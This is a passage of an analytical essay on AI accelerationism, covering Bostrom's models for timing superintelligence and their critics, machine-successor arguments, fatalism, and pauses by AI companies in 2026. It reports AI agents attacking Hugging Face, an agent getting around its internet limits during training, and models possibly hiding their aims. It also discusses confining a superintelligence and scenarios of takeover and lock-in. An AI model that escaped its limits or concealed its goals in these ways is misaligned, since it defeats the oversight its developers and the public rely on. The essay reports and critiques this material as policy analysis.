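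Counting humanity's survival instead of individual lives makes a far bigger difference. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the risk of waiting is that humanity dies out in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and safety work still cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, humanity should launch only when the risk from AI is below about 1%. Starting from 50%, it would have to wait about 38 years instead of nine. The arithmetic is nearly identical, but Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because he counts individuals, who age and die, whereas humanity as a whole renews itself.

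### Fast, then slow

In Bostrom's later, somewhat more realistic models, people should wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future or value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. They should usually wait less if they expect life to be much better after superintelligence. But the advice to hurry and then pause comes mainly from a guess about when safety research works best.

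Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that the lessons still apply. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself in confinement and get it to help them. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of problems they can solve. On these assumptions, a month's delay improves safety much more just after AGI arrives than at any other time. The best pause in his models is then often a few months or years. It can even make sense to hurry before AGI arrives, to reach the productive period while more people are alive to benefit.

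He also considers what happens if researchers can test whether a system is safe. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. The tests he imagines can identify a very unsafe system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would also be useless if the people in charge had already decided to launch.

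This argument depends on a burst of safety progress that is plausible but that nobody has yet seen. Haste may also make the pause impossible. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its competitors, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. A company that arrived first by racing would probably have rivals close behind when he wants it to stop.

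Bostrom gives a long list of ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or move the work to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and several of them also favour waiting until close to the dangerous point. He doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy.

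### The replies to Bostrom

Häggström isn't reassured by that disclaimer and accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte and bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. In his view, Bostrom can recommend haste and then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this calculation first and leaving the one about future generations for later.

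His other objections concern the living people whom Bostrom does count. Bostrom measures how long and how well they live, but many of them also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström suspects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Overruling such people for their own good would be extreme paternalism. He would therefore require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Such a vote would be very hard to hold, but the objection stands without one, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds favour the operation.

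When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, several readers made similar points, and he answered some of them. He said he wouldn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, all things considered, but thought it might deserve a vote in a "moral parliament" of different views. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours delay, but pointed out that they also care about their parents, which favours haste. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the remote future. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. The critic seems right, since someone can want to spend little on future generations and still be horrified at the idea of there being none.

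Another reader showed that a little concern for later generations could justify a much longer wait. He reworked the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. In the table's case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people should launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. People willing to give up that much of their life expectancy could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

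Another objection comes from a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk could stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under his simple model, it would then be better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Almost everyone would reject that bargain. Bostrom could answer that a shared gamble is fairer than a massacre because everybody faces the same odds, but he would need a principle of fairness that the simple model doesn't contain.

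Readers also complained that Bostrom treated superintelligence as the only way to live much longer and ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in cryonics or in medicine against ageing would make it sensible to wait longer. But he thought such medicine had advanced slowly, and that few people wanted to be frozen even if the method already worked. In the paper he does consider a large fall in the death rate before superintelligence. He thinks it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years if people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%.

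A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum defends haste by disputing that the distant future should decide the matter. He says we can't predict the effects of housing policy over thirty years, so we shouldn't make large sacrifices now for benefits over a billion years. He also thinks the argument in "Astronomical Waste" doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth with no intelligent life, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist, and its successors could settle the galaxies instead. The loss would be the eight billion people now alive, which he regards as an absolute disaster, but one to weigh against the billions of lives that AI might save.

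These two points don't fit together well, because if nobody can predict the distant future, nobody can assume that the machines' civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. Most people would also count the end of humanity as a loss beyond the eight billion deaths, even if something intelligent survived. But someone who cares about intelligent life in general, as Verdon does, has less reason to accept Bostrom's ten million years of delay.

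The contributor would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both answers are right if we count only deaths among people now alive. About 62 million people die each year, which is 0.8% of eight billion. Even if superintelligence could end all death immediately, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. That is a low threshold for anyone who starts with a high estimate of the risk.

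The contributor expects a delay to achieve much less, because he thinks the risk is very low and that technologies become safe through use. People made aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia safer by seeing how they failed, not by stopping to think about them in advance. He adds that current models seem well behaved and that there is no evidence they are pretending. Häggström cites growing evidence that models can already take account of their own situation, which might allow a more capable one to hide its aims. If so, good behaviour in everyday use would be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a lift.

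## Does human influence end with superintelligence?

Accelerationists and people who fear AI often agree that building superintelligence would be humanity's last important decision. Some conclude that we should hurry, others that we should take great care, and a few that what we do makes no difference. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which its supporters don't always state.

### The last invention

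The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a capable enough machine would design a better one, and that people would then leave every problem of science and technology to machines. He thought the machines would determine whether this led to utopia or human extermination, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

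Six years later, Good (1965) was in more of a hurry. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In its most famous sentence, Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. If the machine met it, humans would no longer need to invent anything, but they could still decide what the machine's inventions were for.

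Good changed his mind again in old age. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, though it was not read aloud there. Good now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his earlier paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared humanity to lemmings. Over forty years, his attitude had gone from care to haste to something close to resignation, though his forecast of runaway machine intelligence had hardly changed.

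Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his idea, which was that a superintelligent machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have the equivalent of nearly four months to plan its next remark while a guard took ten seconds to answer a question.

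Vinge thought people could still choose some of the initial conditions, although they might not know which nudge would help. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and he compared the event to an avalanche that something small sets off. Land allowed for no such influence in "Meltdown" the following year. He declared that "nothing human makes it out of the near future", a line that Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* quotes.

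### What exactly would end

The end of human influence could mean any of three things:

1. Humans lose the power to decide.
2. Humans cease to exist.
3. Later events no longer depend on anything humans did earlier.

An ordinary will shows that these are separate, though they are easy to confuse. James Smithson, an English chemist who died in 1829, left his fortune to a nephew. If the nephew died without heirs, the money was to go to the United States to found an institution in Washington for the spread of knowledge. After 1829 Smithson had no power and no longer existed, but the Smithsonian Institution exists because of what he wrote. A machine could likewise run a world without people and still pursue aims that people had given it, perhaps by accident.

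Losing the power to decide makes earlier decisions matter more. A government can repeal a bad policy after ten years, but if it hands the policy to a machine that nobody can overrule, the mistake lasts for as long as the machine keeps applying it. The prospect of extinction is also a reason to prepare, since people could try to prevent it. Preparation is pointless only if the future would be the same whatever we did.

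That is a very strong claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, considers one way it could be true. Some force might pull every advanced civilisation towards the same form, wherever it started. Competition could do this if it eliminated every mind that spent effort on anything except growth. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator who holds all the power and, having no rivals, can shape the world however he likes. A superintelligence that had defeated its rivals would be in the same position, and its preferences would depend at least partly on how people had built it.

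Someone could argue instead that our influence will continue but we can't predict its effects. Vinge called the event a singularity because our models of the future stop working there, and an influence is useless for planning if nobody can tell which way it will go. A medieval peasant's cough may have affected which of us were born, but he couldn't have used it to help us. This is a better argument, but it works only if everything about the future is unpredictable. We may have no idea what a superintelligence would discover and still have some idea of what would make it more likely to leave people alive.

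Anyone who is unsure whether human choices matter also has reason to prepare. Suppose someone is 90% sure that they don't, but a safety measure would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point if they do. She should still expect the measure to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which in a population of eight billion amounts to eight million expected lives saved.

### Hurry, take care or do nothing

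Someone who wants to hurry because a superintelligent successor will choose better than we would has to explain why we shouldn't take longer and build one that chooses better still. She must believe either that nearly any superintelligence would be good enough, or that the delay would do more harm than the improvement would do good. Good had a different reason for haste in 1965. He wanted the machine's help with human problems and expected humans to keep control of it.

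The case for great care holds only if people can reliably influence what the successor does. If they couldn't, it would still make sense to refuse to build it, but not to build it slowly.

Good's pessimism of 1998 is not enough to justify doing nothing. Even if nobody can stop machines from taking over, the takeover could go well or badly for the people who live through it, as he recognised in 1959. Whether anyone can influence how superintelligence is developed is a separate question. But if the result were the same whatever people did, nobody would have much reason to speed it up either, except to get it sooner.

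### The case for a successor

Some people think we should be glad if machines succeed us. The best known is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. In *The future of AI*, he suggests that AI is the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and that people should embrace it with courage and pride. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he sees building machines that can themselves invent and design as part of what humanity is for.

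In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons to expect that AIs, or heavily augmented humans, will succeed us. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could settle the matter for everyone. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

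All four are plausible, but they support only a prediction. Sutton welcomes the predicted outcome because he thinks we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already called such machines "mind children" in 1988. Most parents hope their children will outlive them and make their own choices. But they usually hope this for children who share some of their concerns, and they don't expect the children to replace the rest of the family.

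Sutton also argues on political grounds that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AIs autonomy one day, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He thinks we should treat AIs as we should treat other people, by seeking decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear. But cooperation among people works partly because they are roughly equal in strength and need one another, and a superintelligence might not need us. Good once proposed that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us. Vinge called this rule wonderful but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

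The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). He argued that if we could create artificial beings whose lives were much better than ours, with fairly little harm to people already alive, we would have a strong moral reason to let them replace us. The harm might be small if people simply stopped having children. But Häggström's point that many living people want humanity to continue applies here too, and never creating the artificial beings would not wrong them.

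Shiller and Dan Faggella, who writes about AI and posthuman intelligence, make related arguments, but neither recommends building whatever comes soonest. Faggella wants a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future, and he favours international coordination because he doubts that a race would produce one. Someone who cares about the successor's quality has reason to wait until researchers can tell whether a machine is conscious and what it wants.

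### Would a greater mind have better aims?

In 2012 Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the search that used to find the best move will find the worst one just as effectively. The thesis challenges an assumption usually made by people who want to hurry towards a handover, that a more intelligent mind would want better things.

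Land disagrees. In an essay that Palladium quotes, he argues that a mind that deliberately limits its own thinking could never outperform one that keeps extending it. He therefore expects minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake to beat minds with some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. But instrumental convergence implies that a paperclip maker would also have good reason to become more intelligent. Even if Land is right about which mind would win, a mind that valued only thinking might have no use for anyone else.

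Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, have a different reply. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who doesn't care about it. If moral truths are like this, a superintelligence might discover them, as it would discover new theorems, and act on them. For that to happen, moral truths must exist, the machine must find them, and it must do what they require. Someone who gave each of these claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would be only about 34% confident that all three were true.

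The last claim is probably the most doubtful. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the dictator might learn what is good and not care. Some philosophers think this is impossible, because nobody can sincerely believe that something is good without feeling some motivation to pursue it. But even if they are right, a dictator who was happy with his present aims could refuse to study what is good, in case it changed them. A machine could make the same choice, and the more intelligent it was, the better it could foresee the danger to its aims.

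Another argument for optimism is that people who grow very rich eventually get little from spending more on themselves, so anyone who cared even slightly about doing good might end up spending nearly everything on it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that some selfish wants have no limit, as when many people each want to be the richest person in the world. People can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend the wealth of a galaxy on temples to their favourite god. The argument is weaker still for machines, which might not care about doing good at all.

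### Decisions that cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if researchers succeeded in aligning a superintelligence with human interests, some decisions would come too early to leave to it. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people still think at their usual speed and politicians still serve terms of several years. If the 20th century had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

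A small group might, for example, use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Other opportunities disappear once people know who has won. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whichever gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. This is reasonable if extra resources matter less to those who already have plenty. For example, if the value of resources rises with the square root of the amount, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 45% as much as everything, while the gamble is worth 20%. A country that had already won would have no such reason to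 sign, because it could keep everything. It would also have a motive to break an earlier promise, so the two countries would need a means of enforcement that a superintelligence couldn't easily overcome.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some preparation can wait. AI may soon make chemists' manual searches for new drugs redundant, and most of the problems of nanotechnology can probably be left for later. But treaties take years to negotiate, and developers are already deciding whether their models should flatter politicians or challenge them. Those decisions could affect the advice politicians later get from a superintelligence.

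These arguments assume that humans remain in charge for a while, so they wouldn't persuade Land. But choices made before humans lose control could still shape what happens afterwards. Constitutions change partly because the people who wrote them die and later generations read them differently. A machine can copy its aims exactly, and if it pursues them, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "lock-in" for events that make a distribution of power, values or institutions effectively permanent, and gives the arrival of AGI as a key example. The people who build a superintelligence could therefore influence the future for far longer than any lawmaker has, whether or not they intend to.

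Permanence is also a reason to be careful about safety measures. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the whole future 5% worse by locking in more authoritarian rule. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without a world government, the expected value is 99 without one and 95 with one. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who worries about permanent decisions can't just choose whatever makes extinction least likely.

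### Losing influence slowly

Humans might also lose their influence without any single decision. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to keep running. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and humans could end up with almost no say even if no AI tried to seize power.

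A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages will eventually collect less if it neglects its citizens' health and schooling, because they will earn less. If AI companies come to pay nearly all the tax, the government can neglect its citizens without losing money, as the rulers of some oil states have done. The companies would also have more to spend on lobbying, and AI could produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. Citizens could vote against all this, but Kulveit and his co-authors think a loss of influence in one area would make it harder to resist losses in the others.

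Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has since spent and saved the money largely for the benefit of its citizens. That suggests a state can keep serving its citizens when it depends on them less, particularly if it had good institutions first. But Norwegians still staff the ministries, the police and most of the economy, so Norway's experience doesn't show how a state would treat people it hardly needed.

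People may give up their influence willingly. Wolf Tivy, who wrote the Palladium essay, met a technology founder who claimed to side with humans against machines but had put algorithms in important decision-making roles, because human politicians and judges can be corrupt. Tivy sees the same instinct behind bureaucracy, double-entry bookkeeping and the rule of law, which all replace personal trust with procedure. He concedes that this is often useful. A procedure that stops a judge from taking bribes reduces the judge's freedom but increases everyone else's, provided people can still change it.

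If human influence fades in this way, there may be no obvious last chance to protect it. People would have the most bargaining power early on, while employers and governments still needed them, but the danger would also be easiest to ignore then.

### Leaving the question to a later mind

Tivy also objects to people who would accept human extinction for the sake of something greater. They can't say why human life should matter once machines do everything better, so they embrace the machines. In his view, that "just pushes off the question onto hypothetical future superintelligence", which they assume will have an answer. But the superintelligence could ask the same question about itself. If it decided that a greater mind should answer, it would have to build a successor, which could do the same.

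Patients defer to doctors, who know more than they do, but they already know that they want to get well and can usually tell whether the treatment has worked. An accelerationist could argue that it is just as sensible to defer to a machine that knows more. But someone who lets a machine decide what is worth wanting needs some way of recognising a good answer. If he has one, he has already answered part of the question himself, and he can use it to judge whether to trust a particular machine with the decision.

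Tivy's own advice is less convincing. He agrees with Land about a good deal, and he tells readers to stop worrying about humanity's long-term destiny and increase their own power, even if only within a small domain. He accepts that ambitious people who do this might cause human extinction, and calls that "part of the game". For the head of an AI company, following this advice could mean building the machine that replaces everyone. The rest of us would then need to stop him, probably only possible through the kind of collective effort that Tivy dismisses as hopeless.

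## Is accelerationism fatalistic?

Land and Sutton both present the rise of machine intelligence as inevitable, yet both have spent years trying to persuade people to welcome it. Critics see a contradiction. They argue that urging people to speed up an inevitable outcome is pointless, and that if the urging does make a difference, the outcome wasn't inevitable and opponents might prevent it.

### The idle argument

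Philosophers were arguing about the first half of this more than two thousand years ago. In *On Fate*, Cicero reports an objection to the Stoics, who believed that fate determines everything. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. Either way, there is no point in calling one. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

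The Stoic Chrysippus answered that some outcomes are fated only together with the acts that produce them. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. In the same way, a sick man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, points out that the sick man is a harder case, since people sometimes recover without a doctor. She takes Chrysippus to mean that fate includes whatever causes actually bring an outcome about, so the outcome isn't fated to happen regardless of what a person does.

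Chrysippus's reply shows that "inevitable" can mean two things. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does. A fire station will almost certainly answer tonight's emergency calls, but only because somebody will be on duty. If superintelligence is inevitable in the first sense, urging people to build it is pointless. If it is inevitable in the second sense, the urging may be one of its causes, and the accelerationist isn't contradicting himself. But then he can't tell his opponents that resistance is pointless, because the outcome also depends on what they do. Accelerationists are tempted to switch to the first sense when they answer critics, even though they rely on the second when they recruit supporters.

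Cicero adds that Carneades, who headed Plato's Academy, objected to Chrysippus that if earlier causes determine everything, including whether I call the doctor, then nothing seems to be in my power. This is the general problem of free will, and it applies to every choice, including the choice to build an AI. Accelerationists don't have to solve it, since they claim only that history has a certain direction.

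### Antipraxis

Unconditional accelerationists avoid the contradiction by not urging anyone to speed things up. The bloggers Vincent Garton and Edmund Berger set out this position in 2017. Garton called his alternative to praxis, the Marxist word for political action guided by theory, "antipraxis". In the extracts that Neon Vagabond reproduces, he mocks Srnicek and Williams as "managerialists" who believe things will get better once the right movement is in charge. He thinks capital and social complexity dwarf any human plan to direct them. *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (Xenogothic, 2020) quotes his reply to anyone who asks what is to be done: "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go".

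Garton says this can't mean "do nothing", because that would still be an answer, and a dull one, to a question he rejects. He thinks people are free to pursue whatever they find good or interesting, provided they realise they are mainly serving ends other than their own. A programmer might write encryption software because she enjoys the work and values privacy, without expecting it to move society in a direction she has chosen.

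In *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017), Berger argues that politics can't steer the process because trade and technology feed on each other, making society too complex for any government or political movement to keep track of. He uses the example of homeostats, machines built by the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. Each one kept changing its settings until it and its neighbours were stable. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have about 390,000 combinations, and they could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred would have about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations, and finding a stable one could take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger infers that a society could steer itself only by becoming less complex, which would mean restricting trade, movement and invention. He doesn't think this is likely.

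The enormous figure depends on connecting every homeostat to every other. If the hundred were divided into 25 separate groups of four, they could all settle within seconds. Ashby concluded that a brain must consist largely of loosely connected parts. Governments can likewise control one thing without controlling everything. Countries all over the world stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, the last in 2021, and none had to plan the rest of its economy to do it.

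Berger also expected rising complexity to make size a liability and to favour small firms and individuals. But a handful of very large companies build the most advanced AI, using chips from even fewer manufacturers, so it is probably easier to control than most technologies.

A commenter on Berger's essay raised a different worry, that if most people give up steering, they should expect some person or group to steer without their knowledge. Berger recommends that people act as individuals, for example by trading outside the state's reach or by leaving, but this would do little to stop a well-organised company or government from taking advantage of everyone else's restraint.

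The blog Xenogothic has a more hopeful version, in which people act outside institutions and let the institutions adapt. It gives the example of sex, where people followed their desires over the past century and marriage changed as a result. This is partly true, but campaigners also had to change the law. Men in England could go to prison for sleeping with each other until Parliament began to reform the law in 1967. *A Matter of Style* (Xenogothic, 2020) quotes another accelerationist with a more passive view, that capital does the accelerating and accelerationists should measure it and stay out of the way.

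Antipraxis escapes the objection, because it is consistent to decline to steer something you think nobody can steer. But it leaves Garton unable to give anyone a reason to want acceleration, or to leave it alone. Under antipraxis, a woman who wants above all to ban superintelligence is also free to try. Garton can tell her only that it won't work, and whether it would depends on facts about chips, companies and governments that his argument doesn't address.

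### Belief as a cause

Land's answer is closer to that of Chrysippus, who argued that even if a patient is fated to recover, calling the doctor can be part of what brings the recovery about. Land uses "hyperstition" for ideas that help make themselves real. The belief that superintelligence is coming attracts money and the engineers who might build it, so Land's essays could be among the causes of the future they describe. Writing them would then not be pointless, even if that future is inevitable.

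But a process that depends on people believing in it can fail if they stop, and a forecast can deter people as easily as it attracts them. If drivers hear on the radio that a road will be jammed by noon, enough of them may avoid it to keep it clear. Predictions like Good's and Vinge's inspired many people who now work on AI safety, as well as many who want to build superintelligence. Land can't know in advance which effect will be stronger, so he can't infer from hyperstition that the outcome is certain.

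Slavoj Žižek, the Slovenian philosopher, objects in Compact that Land's theory is a form of historical determinism. He argues that Land takes one tendency of capitalism, the dissolving of every stable form of life, and treats its endpoint as history's predetermined goal. Although that endpoint is human extinction, Žižek calls the theory "far too optimistic" because he thinks Land is too confident that history will reach any endpoint. He contrasts Land's theory with Freud's death drive, which he interprets as a process that keeps missing its final point.

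Land could reply that his theory needs no goal, since an avalanche reaches the valley without aiming at it. But an avalanche stops when the slope levels out, and a bank run, which also feeds on itself, ends when the central bank steps in or the money runs out. Positive feedback explains why a process speeds up, but not where it ends. For the process to reach superintelligence, competition must also keep selecting for intelligence, and nothing must interrupt it first. Žižek gives no evidence that history behaves like the death drive, but he is right that Land's destination is an extra assumption.

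### A fixed destination and an open date

Effective accelerationists tend to describe the growth of intelligence as something the universe favours, but they also campaign hard against anyone who might delay it. These positions are consistent if the outcome is certain but its timing isn't. A patient who is sure to recover may still call a doctor, because he would rather be well in a week than in a month. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, bringing it forward by a month would save millions of lives.

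That fully answers the charge of idleness, but it also helps opponents of acceleration. If supporters can bring the arrival of superintelligence forward, opponents can delay it, and the world will have changed by the time it arrives. Ten years later, a different company might be in the lead, and researchers might know how to control what they had built. People care a great deal about such differences, so even if superintelligence were inevitable, most of what they care about would still be undecided.

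The destination is also probably not fixed for us. Verdon's theory concerns matter in general, so even if he is right about thermodynamics, the universe could produce intelligence on another planet after we had destroyed ourselves on this one. And bayeslord's fear of a world government that halts progress makes sense only if people can halt progress.

### Inventions that come in pairs

The best recent case for inevitability relies on the history of technology instead of physics. It comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that each invention depends on earlier ones and that somebody makes it soon after it becomes possible.

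Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of extracting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person needed special explanation.

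Barnett and colleagues add that whole civilisations develop in similar ways. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. AI seems to fit the pattern. By the three founders' estimate, the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

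Multiple discovery is good evidence that no single inventor matters much, but weaker evidence that everyone together couldn't stop. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 30% chance of succeeding at something in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If one laboratory drops out for reasons of conscience, that chance falls only to 96%. But if a rule that binds all ten cuts each one's chance to 3%, it falls to 26%. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law and for the same customers, so a law that removed the reward would have affected both.

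The historical evidence is also mixed. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals, but people could have pushed carts themselves. Builders also forgot how to make Roman concrete for most of two thousand years. One might answer that wheels did reach Mexico and that engineers did recover the concrete, but Drago objects that a theory can't be proved wrong if its defenders can always answer "wait longer." He is right about the logic. But wheeled transport came to Mexico with the Spanish conquest, which lends some support to the Mechanize founders' underlying point that a society without a powerful technology may one day meet a society that has it.

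The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago replies that people who believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. This is the idle argument again, and it fails for the same reason. The founders think automation will come sooner if more engineers work on it, and they want their company to be part of it.

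His complaint about blame is better. He thinks a belief in inevitable technology lets people feel blameless for building it, so he named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. A man who steals an unlocked bicycle can't excuse himself by saying that another thief would have taken it. Barnett and colleagues don't rely only on that excuse. They also argue that full automation would bring abundance and longer lives. Their defense depends on whether they are right about those benefits, because inevitability wouldn't excuse them if they were wrong.

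### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning looks like an exception to the rule, because nobody is known to have cloned a person since Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Barnett and colleagues reply that banning cloning puts a country at no disadvantage for decades, because a cloned genius would still have to grow up. They treat the decline of nuclear power in America as another special case, because coal and gas can replace it.

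Both explanations are convincing, and they make cloning a poor precedent for AI. But as Drago notes, they also narrow the theory. It began as a claim about technology in general and now covers only technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. The founders say bans on those technologies fail. The American government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

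Aguirre thinks humanity can choose, and lists nuclear technologies, other weapons of mass destruction and space weapons among the things it has already limited. The record on weapons is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly built a huge programme to make them. Nuclear weapons spread less than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, alliances and threats seem to have affected how many countries got the bomb, though they came too late to prevent it from being built at all.

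Partial success of that kind might not be enough for AI. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but even one superintelligence might be too many if nobody could control it. However, the Mechanize founders' rule covers only technologies that give their owners an advantage, and Aguirre doubts that superintelligence would do so.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is only a partial test of the Mechanize founders' view, but it is a strong example of competition weakening a promise.

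Events that summer and autumn supported them less. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

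On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

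Companies can therefore stop, even when stopping is expensive. But Barnett and colleagues never denied that people can cause delays, and most of these stops were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. Anthropic estimates that the length of task an AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if every company in the world had stopped for two weeks, the longest tasks an AI could complete would have been only about 8% shorter.

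The other companies carried on after the September incident. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. Google also kept going when Anthropic held back its next model later in the autumn. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. But he was describing a choice, and a later government could choose differently.

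A delay changes the course of a technology if something important is different when work resumes. If OpenAI used its pause to learn how to build models that stay within their limits, people would get a safer technology slightly later, and the added safety would matter far more than the delay. If it resumed with the same methods because its rivals were catching up, the pause would have delayed its work without changing the direction of AI development. A law that bound every company would be better evidence that people can steer AI, but at the end of November Amodei was still only proposing one.

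### When expecting a race causes one

Whether companies stop depends partly on whether they expect others to. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer a joint pause to anything else. Each values a joint pause at 3, racing while the other pauses at 2, a race at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If a laboratory thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to it and racing is worth

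2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

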